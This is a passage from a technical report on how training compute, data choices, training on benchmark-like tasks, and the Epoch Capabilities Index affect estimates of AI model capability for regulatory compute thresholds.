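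The first confound is how developers divide training compute between model size and data. The compute-optimal division gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A common rule of thumb, based on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call training on more tokens per parameter than this over-training, although the model keeps improving. Developers do it because a smaller model costs less to run, and if the model is widely used, the savings can exceed the extra cost of training.

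Over-training is now so common that researchers build it into their experiments. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained all their models on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, because they considered this typical. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for training more than four times past the compute-optimal point. *ArchSpace* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 130 tokens per parameter.

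Commercial models can go much further. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and uses 1,875 tokens per parameter. By the rule of thumb, the best use of the same compute would be a model with about 77 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably score higher but would need nearly ten times as much computation to produce each token.

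Someone who knew the smaller model's size but not its token count might assume 20 tokens per parameter and estimate 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 94 times too low. An estimate from benchmark scores would also be too low if the trend line came from compute-optimal models, because an over-trained model scores lower than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute. Either error could make a model just over a threshold appear to be under it. The trees for the 92 models are less exposed to this problem because they use parameters and tokens as separate features.

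### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, replace the single one. For each token, a small router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model can therefore store much more in its parameters without a matching increase in computation per token.

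DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example. Most of its layers have 257 experts, which hold about 11.3 billion of the layer's 11.5 billion parameters, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The whole model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, as DeepSeek (2024) reports, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives very different results for the active and total parameters:

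Active: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is correct, because an expert performs no computation on tokens that the router doesn't send to it. This figure is a third of the EU threshold. The second is 18 times as large and would wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

The hardware figures confirm this. DeepSeek's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the first figure by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of its peak of about 10^15. The second figure would require more than 6 × 10^15, which is beyond the chip's limit even in the parts of training where low-precision arithmetic can double the peak. Extending the model to longer texts and training it to follow instructions added less than 5% to the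 chip-hours.

DeepSeek also tested its base model against two large dense models under the same conditions. Loss is measured in bits per byte on a varied collection of text, and lower is better. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems.

| Base model | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.548 | 87.1 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.638 | 85.0 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
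| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.542 | 84.4 | 49.0 | 54.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on all three benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. An outsider who assumed that both models followed Llama's trend would estimate that DeepSeek-V3 used more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that it exceeded the EU threshold. But the direction of the error depends on the benchmark. On a reading test for high school students, Llama scored 56.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.3%.

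The mixture-of-experts design can't be the only reason for the scores, because the companies also used different data and training methods. For instance, DeepSeek trained its model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. In a controlled test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% but slightly lowered the MMLU score. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model solved about 15 more. Even so, a change in the training objective may noticeably alter one score and barely affect another.

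### Filtered, synthetic and distilled data

Llama had a much lower loss than Qwen2.5 in the table above, yet Qwen2.5 did better on MATH, probably because their training data prepared them for different things. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 snapshots of models in training to study how the loss on ordinary text relates to the loss on benchmark answers. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, had little effect, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture. This finding is about what a model can do at a given loss, so a better architecture could still reach that loss with less compute.

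Better data can also reduce the compute a model needs. Developers filter web text to remove duplicates, spam and other pages that teach a model little. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with FineWeb-Edu, a version that focuses on educational pages. With the same architecture and training recipe, a model needs about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute on FineWeb as on FineWeb-Edu to reach the same projected benchmark scores. If this ratio held for much larger models, training with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on FineWeb-Edu would give about the same projected scores as 10^25 FLOP on FineWeb.

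The most extensive controlled comparison of data comes from Magnusson and colleagues, who trained 1,050 models using 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three random seeds. They tested whether small models could show which data would be best for larger ones. The ranking of recipes at 150 million parameters correctly identified the better of two recipes at a billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. Better data therefore usually keeps its advantage as models grow, but the order of two recipes can reverse. A fixed intercept for each series accounts for a lasting advantage but not for these reversals.

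Data that lowers the training loss does not always raise benchmark scores. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes three configurations for a later stage of training, each with a lower loss than the one before but worse benchmark scores. The report attributes this to a mismatch between the benchmark tasks and the training text, only about 10% of which was code. In the *ArchSpace* experiments, the final losses were all within 1% of the lowest, and the run with the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score.

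When a model is trained on synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training, its compute figure leaves out the compute used by the model that wrote the text, as already seen with Microsoft's Phi models. Liu and colleagues found that Phi and other recent models trained on synthetic data produced more question words when writing freely. This suggests that the data contained many questions and answers, which could help a model on benchmarks that use this format.

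Distillation transfers capability more directly. In one common form, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and a "student" model trains on the answers. The student can learn problem-solving methods that would otherwise require much more training. DeepSeek tested this by training an earlier model, V2.5, on worked solutions derived from its reasoning model R1. V2.5's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

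For DeepSeek-V3, training after both the main run and the extension to longer texts took only 5,000 chip hours, or about 0.2% of the total. This figure includes distillation from R1 but not the compute used to train R1. A regulator who attributed the higher scores to DeepSeek-V3's own compute would therefore overestimate that compute. Some of the improvement in mathematics also came with more test-time compute, as the average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. On the programming benchmark, answers became only 9% longer.

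### Random variation and the value of a first model

Two training runs can also differ by chance, because each starts from random parameter values and sees the data in a random order. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some data recipes, the scores of their billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs with different random seeds. If scores rise ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, 2 points is the gain expected from about 1.6 times as much compute. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a released model was a lucky run. Of the 40 reports Türkoğlu examined, only four mention more than one training run.

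Differences between series are often larger. Choshen and colleagues collected data on 485 models from more than 40 series and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They used the same kind of formula as before, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, to predict the loss of the largest model in a series from the smaller ones. All five fitted values varied widely across series, including a and b, which determine how quickly more parameters and data reduce the loss. Even good predictions were typically off by about 4%, similar to the effect of changing the random seed.

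They also tested how well a forecaster can predict the loss of models in a new series from a single model size. They took the values of A and a from earlier research and estimated the others from snapshots of one model during training. This worked very well for OLMo, an open series from the Allen Institute for AI, where snapshots of a model with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of one with 7 billion to within 1%. It worked badly for Meta's OPT series, where predictions for the model with 175 billion parameters were off by 37% when based on the model with 8.7 billion, 25% when based on the one with 13 billion and 15% when based on the one with 30 billion. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18% across the series studied.

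Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe number for fitting a scaling law, and the models can be small. Snapshots taken during training help a great deal, and researchers can usually estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training.

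## Training on the kind of task a benchmark contains

Training data can also prepare a model for a particular benchmark. The clearest case is contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's questions or answers and the model may score well by remembering them. Researchers agree that developers should keep test questions out of training, but the questions often get in anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination as a reason for abandoning that leading programming benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

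Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's breaks no rule. A developer that expects multiple-choice exams can train its model on other multiple-choice exams, much as a student works through practice papers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a recent example and reports no run of 13 words shared between the training text and the benchmarks checked. Such training can still raise scores a great deal, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt showed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) by giving every model the same preparation.

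### Equal preparation for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because around then developers began to report practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, for instance, included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. Others, including the developers of Llama 3, chose their data mix partly by testing which mixes led to good benchmark scores.

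To compare older and newer models at equal compute, the researchers fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C - c) + g × new

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and a is the gain from further compute. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after the cutoff and 0 for the rest, so g is the average gap between newer and older models with the same compute.

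The researchers then fine-tuned all the models and fitted the formula again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Each model was trained on its set three times. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice set added less than 0.005% to the training compute of a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

The table shows the size of the gap in percentage points, whichever group was ahead. The last three benchmarks are harder. GPQA has difficult science questions, MMLU Pro has ten answer options instead of four, and MATH Level 5 has the hardest problems in the MATH collection.

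| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The gap was significant on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, so newer models may really be better at these tasks. But the fine-tuning data also suited these two benchmarks less well, since most of the multiple-choice questions in that data had only four options. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the gap after fine-tuning to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. A similar experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models reduced the gap from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

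### Why preparation is a likely explanation

The best evidence against contamination as the main cause of newer models' lead comes from changing the format of the questions. Evaluators normally score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank to less than a point. If newer models led because they had memorized the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

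The researchers also recreated the gap deliberately by fine-tuning older models once on the task data. This raised scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K, slightly more than the original gaps. When they then fine-tuned both these models and the versions that had not been trained on the task data, the difference disappeared.

This shows that task training could have produced the gap, but outsiders can't observe how much of it most developers did. The explanation assumes that fine-tuning afterwards works much like including task data in pretraining, and that there was enough of it to prepare all the models equally. MMLU scores still rose with compute after fine-tuning, so it did not just push all models toward the same score. The formula also fitted the scores better than before, explaining 99% of the variation instead of 94%. The evidence is weaker for today's largest models,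 since none of the 56 models used more than about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

Preparation may also explain some of the differences in compute efficiency that Ruan and colleagues measured. Before fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored higher than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three series followed similar trends.

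*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, describes a method that selects web pages resembling the training examples of ten standard benchmarks. Models trained on these pages needed 2.1 times less compute to reach the same scores as models trained on a strong existing dataset. The experiments went up to only 10^22 FLOP, but if that ratio held at larger scales, a model trained on matched data with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would score about as well on these benchmarks as one trained on the existing dataset with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Targeting these benchmarks made the models worse at a broader range of tasks.

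### Sudden jumps and trends over time

Task training also makes apparent jumps in ability begin at lower compute, and can make them look less sudden. On MMLU, the older models scored little better than chance until about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, after which scores rose quickly. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, 23 times less compute. A straight line against log compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 320,000 examples lowered the starting point from 2.2 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

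Small models therefore had more ability than their scores suggested, but they couldn't yet use it in the form the test required. A researcher who fine-tunes small models first has a better chance of predicting how larger ones will do.

The effect on trends over time is more troublesome, because if developers prepare their models better each year, scores at a given level of compute will rise even if nothing else improves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress as the area between two curves of the best scores at each level of compute, one for models from before November 2023 and one that also includes newer models. Fine-tuning reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so most of the apparent progress per unit of compute came from preparation.

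A forecast based on such a trend can predict that a model will reach a threshold earlier than it does. In the earlier example, the best score was 18 points below the threshold and rose by 12 points a year, so a model would reach the threshold in 18 months. Suppose 5 of those 12 points came from better preparation. If developers have already prepared their models about as well as they can, the score will rise by only 7 points a year, and reaching the threshold will take about 31 months.

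A forecast can also be too late if its trend is fitted to models that weren't trained on the kind of task the benchmark contains, because the trend leaves out the rise in scores when developers start that training. On GSM8K, the rise was about 19 points at equal compute. A rise of that size could put a model over a capability threshold well before the predicted date.

### Whether equal preparation makes benchmarks agree

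If unequal preparation distorts scores, removing it should make different benchmarks rank models more consistently. The same group tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026; first released in 2025). They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 models in total. For each benchmark, every model received the same set of up to 50,000 training examples.

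They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two benchmarks put all models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs of models. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

To check whether fine-tuning had created this agreement rather than revealed it, the researchers also measured how well the base models predicted new text before fine-tuning. The models' ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the models already differed in some underlying ability.

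The first principal component, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability, explained 86% of the variance after equal preparation, up from 70%. Some of what looks like separate skills may therefore be uneven preparation. But Zhang and colleagues included no programming benchmarks, and most of their tests were multiple choice, so programming could still be a separate skill. They also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve many models, which may have made the agreement look somewhat stronger than it would be in general.

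### Tests of the idea in 2026

Equal preparation is hard to define because the result depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small math model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on competition problems varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. After training on that example, the model answers the benchmark's questions many times without the answer key, and further training rewards it for matching its own most common answer. This raised the correlation between model rankings on two math benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. The method doesn't suit programming, where correct programs can look very different from each other.

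Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a 7-billion-parameter math model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After equal preparation, the average gap almost disappeared, though differences in how the researchers ran the tests could explain part of the change. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so equal preparation doesn't remove everything a model learns from a stronger one.

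Other studies suggest that familiarity with specific questions still matters. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on new versions of problems from the AIME, an American high school math contest. On one set of variants, scores fell 12.8 points for the 2024 contest and 6.9 points for the 2025 contest, as one would expect if the older problems appeared more often in training data.

Contamination is also hard to distinguish from legitimate practice. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of test questions and for tasks with the same solution. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The 13-word check used for Nemotron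 3.5 Super is a filter of this kind and would miss most of them.

### Choosing between adjusted and unadjusted scores

A regulator may have good reason to prefer the unadjusted score. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether the ability came from scale or from practice on similar tasks. The adjusted score measures a fine-tuned version of the model that the developer may never release. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready for deployment.

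The strength of this argument depends on what the model has learned. Practice on math problems can produce real mathematical ability, but the newer models led on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple choice. The gains can also be narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included reworded questions from half of a reasoning benchmark, with these questions about as common as they estimated them to be in real training data. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In their experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison tests were imperfect.

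The unadjusted score can also understate the risk, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. In Wang and Heckel's experiments, a base model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6% on a set of competition problems, but scored 40.5% after further training. A regulator who looked only at the published score would have missed most of what the model could do after this cheap training.

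The adjusted score is better for estimating training compute, because different model series fall closer to a common trend when the models are equally prepared for the benchmark. It could help with open models such as Mixtral, whose training compute is undisclosed. Distillation would still cause errors in these estimates.

The choice between unadjusted and adjusted scores for inferring capability from compute depends on what the rule is meant to control. Unadjusted scores show what models with a given amount of compute can do as released, and adjusted scores show what they could do if users gave them some extra training. A forecast should use the same kind of score as the threshold. If the threshold uses unadjusted scores, the forecaster also needs to estimate how much of the past rise came from training on the kind of task the benchmark contains.

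Outsiders usually can't give closed models equal preparation, so they have to rely on new versions of test questions, as in *VeRA*. Equal preparation changes a model's parameters, which requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service that allows the same training for every model. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't make fine-tuning easy. New versions of questions require only the model's answers, but they reveal familiarity with particular questions and don't remove any advantage from practicing the same kind of task.

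## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many different tests into a single number for general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which Epoch AI developed with Google DeepMind. Outsiders can rarely retrain a closed model to prepare it equally for a test, but they can use this method because it requires only benchmark scores, even when the model's size, data and training compute are unknown.

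The main difficulty is missing scores. Principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues used, needs scores for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. Those scores do not exist for models released years apart, because developers stop running easy tests on new models and few people run hard new tests on old ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

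### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method borrows from item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(-slope × (C - D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

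Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures. The last two apply the same formula to the scores of recent models. *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the following month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

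| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | Almost 100% |

Between index scores of 145 and 150, ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does. Between 166 and 174, ARC-AGI is saturated and its expected scores differ by only about a point, while WeirdML's still differ by seven. A model's index score therefore depends mostly on benchmarks of about the right difficulty for it, and these change as models improve.

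Epoch AI adjusts some scores before fitting the curves. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it counts 25% as zero, because a model can get that by guessing. It also corrects for known errors in the answer key. The first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so the best possible score was 57%. Epoch AI therefore counts a score of 40% as about 70%.

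### Comparing models that never took the same test

An invented example shows how the method links models. Model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. Scores in parentheses are predictions for tests the model didn't take.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (5%) | 110 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 130 |
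| C | (98%) | 73% | 150 |

The gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty is the natural logarithm of score / (1 - score), divided by the slope. Model B's 88% on the easy test puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and its 27% on the hard test puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one. Model A is level with the easy test, and model C is 10 points above the hard test, so model C is 40 points more capable than model A. Setting B's capability at 130 gives the values in the last column.

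The comparison is only as reliable as model B's scores. Suppose B's developer had trained it on tasks like those in the hard test, raising its score there from 27% to 50%. The hard test's estimated difficulty would then fall from 140 to 130, and model C's estimated capability would fall from 150 to 140, although model C had not changed. In the real data, many models link each pair of tests, so separate errors partly cancel out, unless most of those models were trained on tasks like those in the same test.

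The example also assumes that the slopes are known. In practice, Ho and colleagues had to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. They searched for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

### Anchors, uncertainty and sparse data

The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81. The index now uses these two models as its fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale originally used the freezing and boiling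 points of water.

A score of 160 therefore means only that the model is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above the midpoint between the two anchors. Epoch AI cautions that a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models come in, because Epoch fits all the data together. If a legal threshold were written as a number on the index, these changes would shift it relative to the models it was meant to cover.

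Ho and colleagues originally set each model's error bar by moving its capability up or down until the overall error of the fit grew by 5%. This shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but not how likely the true value is to fall within the bar. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model, and reports their average with a 90% credible interval. This interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions hold. The two anchor models' scores are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

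These intervals treat differences between predicted and actual scores as random noise, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. They don't cover errors that push many scores in the same direction. If a developer has prepared its model for most of the benchmarks in the index, the scores may agree closely with one another and produce a narrow interval around a value that is too high.

Sparse data make the estimates less reliable. When Ho and colleagues included models with fewer benchmark results, most capability estimates barely changed, but more models received implausibly high or low ones. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after adjustment, and it leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few results. Ho and colleagues also think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new and very hard benchmarks, because hardly any model does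 well on them yet and the data come mostly from the flat part of the curve.

### Preparation and compute efficiency remain

The index can correct for saturation and missing results, but not for scores that misrepresent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had optimized their models for particular benchmarks. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine that leading developers had reported in their own publications with ten that they hadn't. Models' estimated capabilities were higher on the reported benchmarks by about two months of progress, a difference that was not statistically significant.

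This is only weak evidence that preparation doesn't matter. A developer can train for a benchmark without reporting its score, and practice on math or programming tasks would help with benchmarks in both groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the effect more directly by changing the models' training, and found large effects. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index would make these models look closer in capability to closed models than they are.

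Models also still differ in how much training compute they need to reach a given score. In data Epoch AI published for a 2025 version of the index, DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.4 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1, although Llama used more than ten times as much training compute. Among closed models, Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

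Each model series also needs its own line relating capability to compute, as on Ruan and colleagues' scale. In Ho and colleagues' fits, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.46 units on the original scale in the Llama 2 series, but by only 0.28 in the Llama 3.1 series.

### One model at several effort settings

Users can often choose how much test-time compute a model spends on reasoning, so the same model can get very different scores without further training. The 2025 version of the index scored different settings of the same model separately. The table shows three models' results on a practice version of the AIME math contest. For the Claude models, the setting is the number of tokens allowed for thinking.

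| Model | Setting | Math contest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No thinking | 22% | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16,000 tokens | 47% | 138.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64,000 tokens | 58% | 139.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No thinking | 36% | 138.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32,000 tokens | 78% | 142.5 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 87% | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 | High | 91% | 149.6 |

Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's index score by 4.4 points, more than the 3.6-point difference between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without thinking, it ranked below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model seven months older, with 64,000 tokens for thinking. But the benefit depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3% on FrontierMath both without thinking and with 64,000 tokens. GPT-5's index score fell slightly at the higher setting, although its scores on the math contest and FrontierMath rose.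 A difference of a few tenths of a point in the index is therefore probably not meaningful.

Epoch AI now publishes one score per model. It uses the model's best result on each benchmark at any setting, to measure the upper end of what the model can do. This avoids ranking one model at full effort against another at low effort when both have results at several settings. But the best results may come from different settings on different benchmarks, so the combined score may not describe the model at any single setting a user could choose. A model tested at five settings also has more chances of a lucky result than one tested once.

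A model's best result also doesn't show what it could do with more effort than anyone has tried. In a study of offensive hacking described by The Decoder, researchers measured models' time horizons, meaning how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. It would have exceeded an eight-hour capability threshold only with the larger budget.

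Other parts of elicitation cause smaller differences that are harder to trace, because evaluators often don't report the prompt they used or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Epoch AI has found that its own result for a model can differ from other published results on the same benchmark, and it attributes this to evaluation settings. For 14 older benchmarks, the index relies on scores from the models' developers, who may choose the most flattering ones. Epoch AI limits this problem by running some benchmarks itself and adding results from independent leaderboards.

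### Testing the idea of a single capability

The formula assumes that one number can describe how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't literally true, but found that it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of the exceptions followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found the same pattern in similar data and used the name "Claudiness" for strong programming combined with weaker vision and math.

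Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a more demanding test, using a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. The company Artificial Analysis runs the leaderboard and tests all the models in the same way. After screening, the sample had 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. Zhu asked whether these four measure something that the others don't, and set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

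Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but first sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. This is weaker evidence for a single capability than it appears, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which alone would make the benchmarks agree. Release dates explained about half of the variation in the first factor.

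To remove this effect, Zhu calculated how far each score lay above or below the score expected for a model released on that date, and repeated the analysis on these differences. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just under the 15-point drop that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial date effect. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date probably explains part of the apparent general capability, but the size of the effect is unclear from this sample.

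Zhu's other two tests had conflicting results for the economic benchmarks. The first was whether they form a separate factor after the date adjustment. They don't under the rule set in advance, because only one factor was stronger than chance would produce. The second test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear for the four economic benchmarks together and for three of them individually.

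Both results can be right. A new factor has to stand out clearly from random noise, which is difficult with 96 configurations, whereas a small gain in prediction can show up in the same sample. The predictive result has weaknesses, though. The three factors predicted better than the simple average with linear methods, which fit the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. They also predicted most of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it.

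On this evidence, a single number summarizes the difference between a 2023 model and a 2026 model well, but it captures less of the difference between models released in the same month. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" requires the second kind of comparison, because it is relative to the most advanced models of the time. The study also doesn't establish how well a general number describes dangerous skills, since none of the 12 benchmarks was designed to test hacking or the ability to help someone build a weapon.

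### How far open models lag, in general and in cybersecurity

Epoch AI also has indexes for individual fields, such as math and cybersecurity. For fields other than cybersecurity, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field alone. A model with 160 in math and 155 overall does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with 160 overall. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for that field Epoch AI adds 34 of them and refits the scale, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. It scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the indexes can't show whether models are improving faster at hacking than at math over the long run, but they can show sudden jumps.

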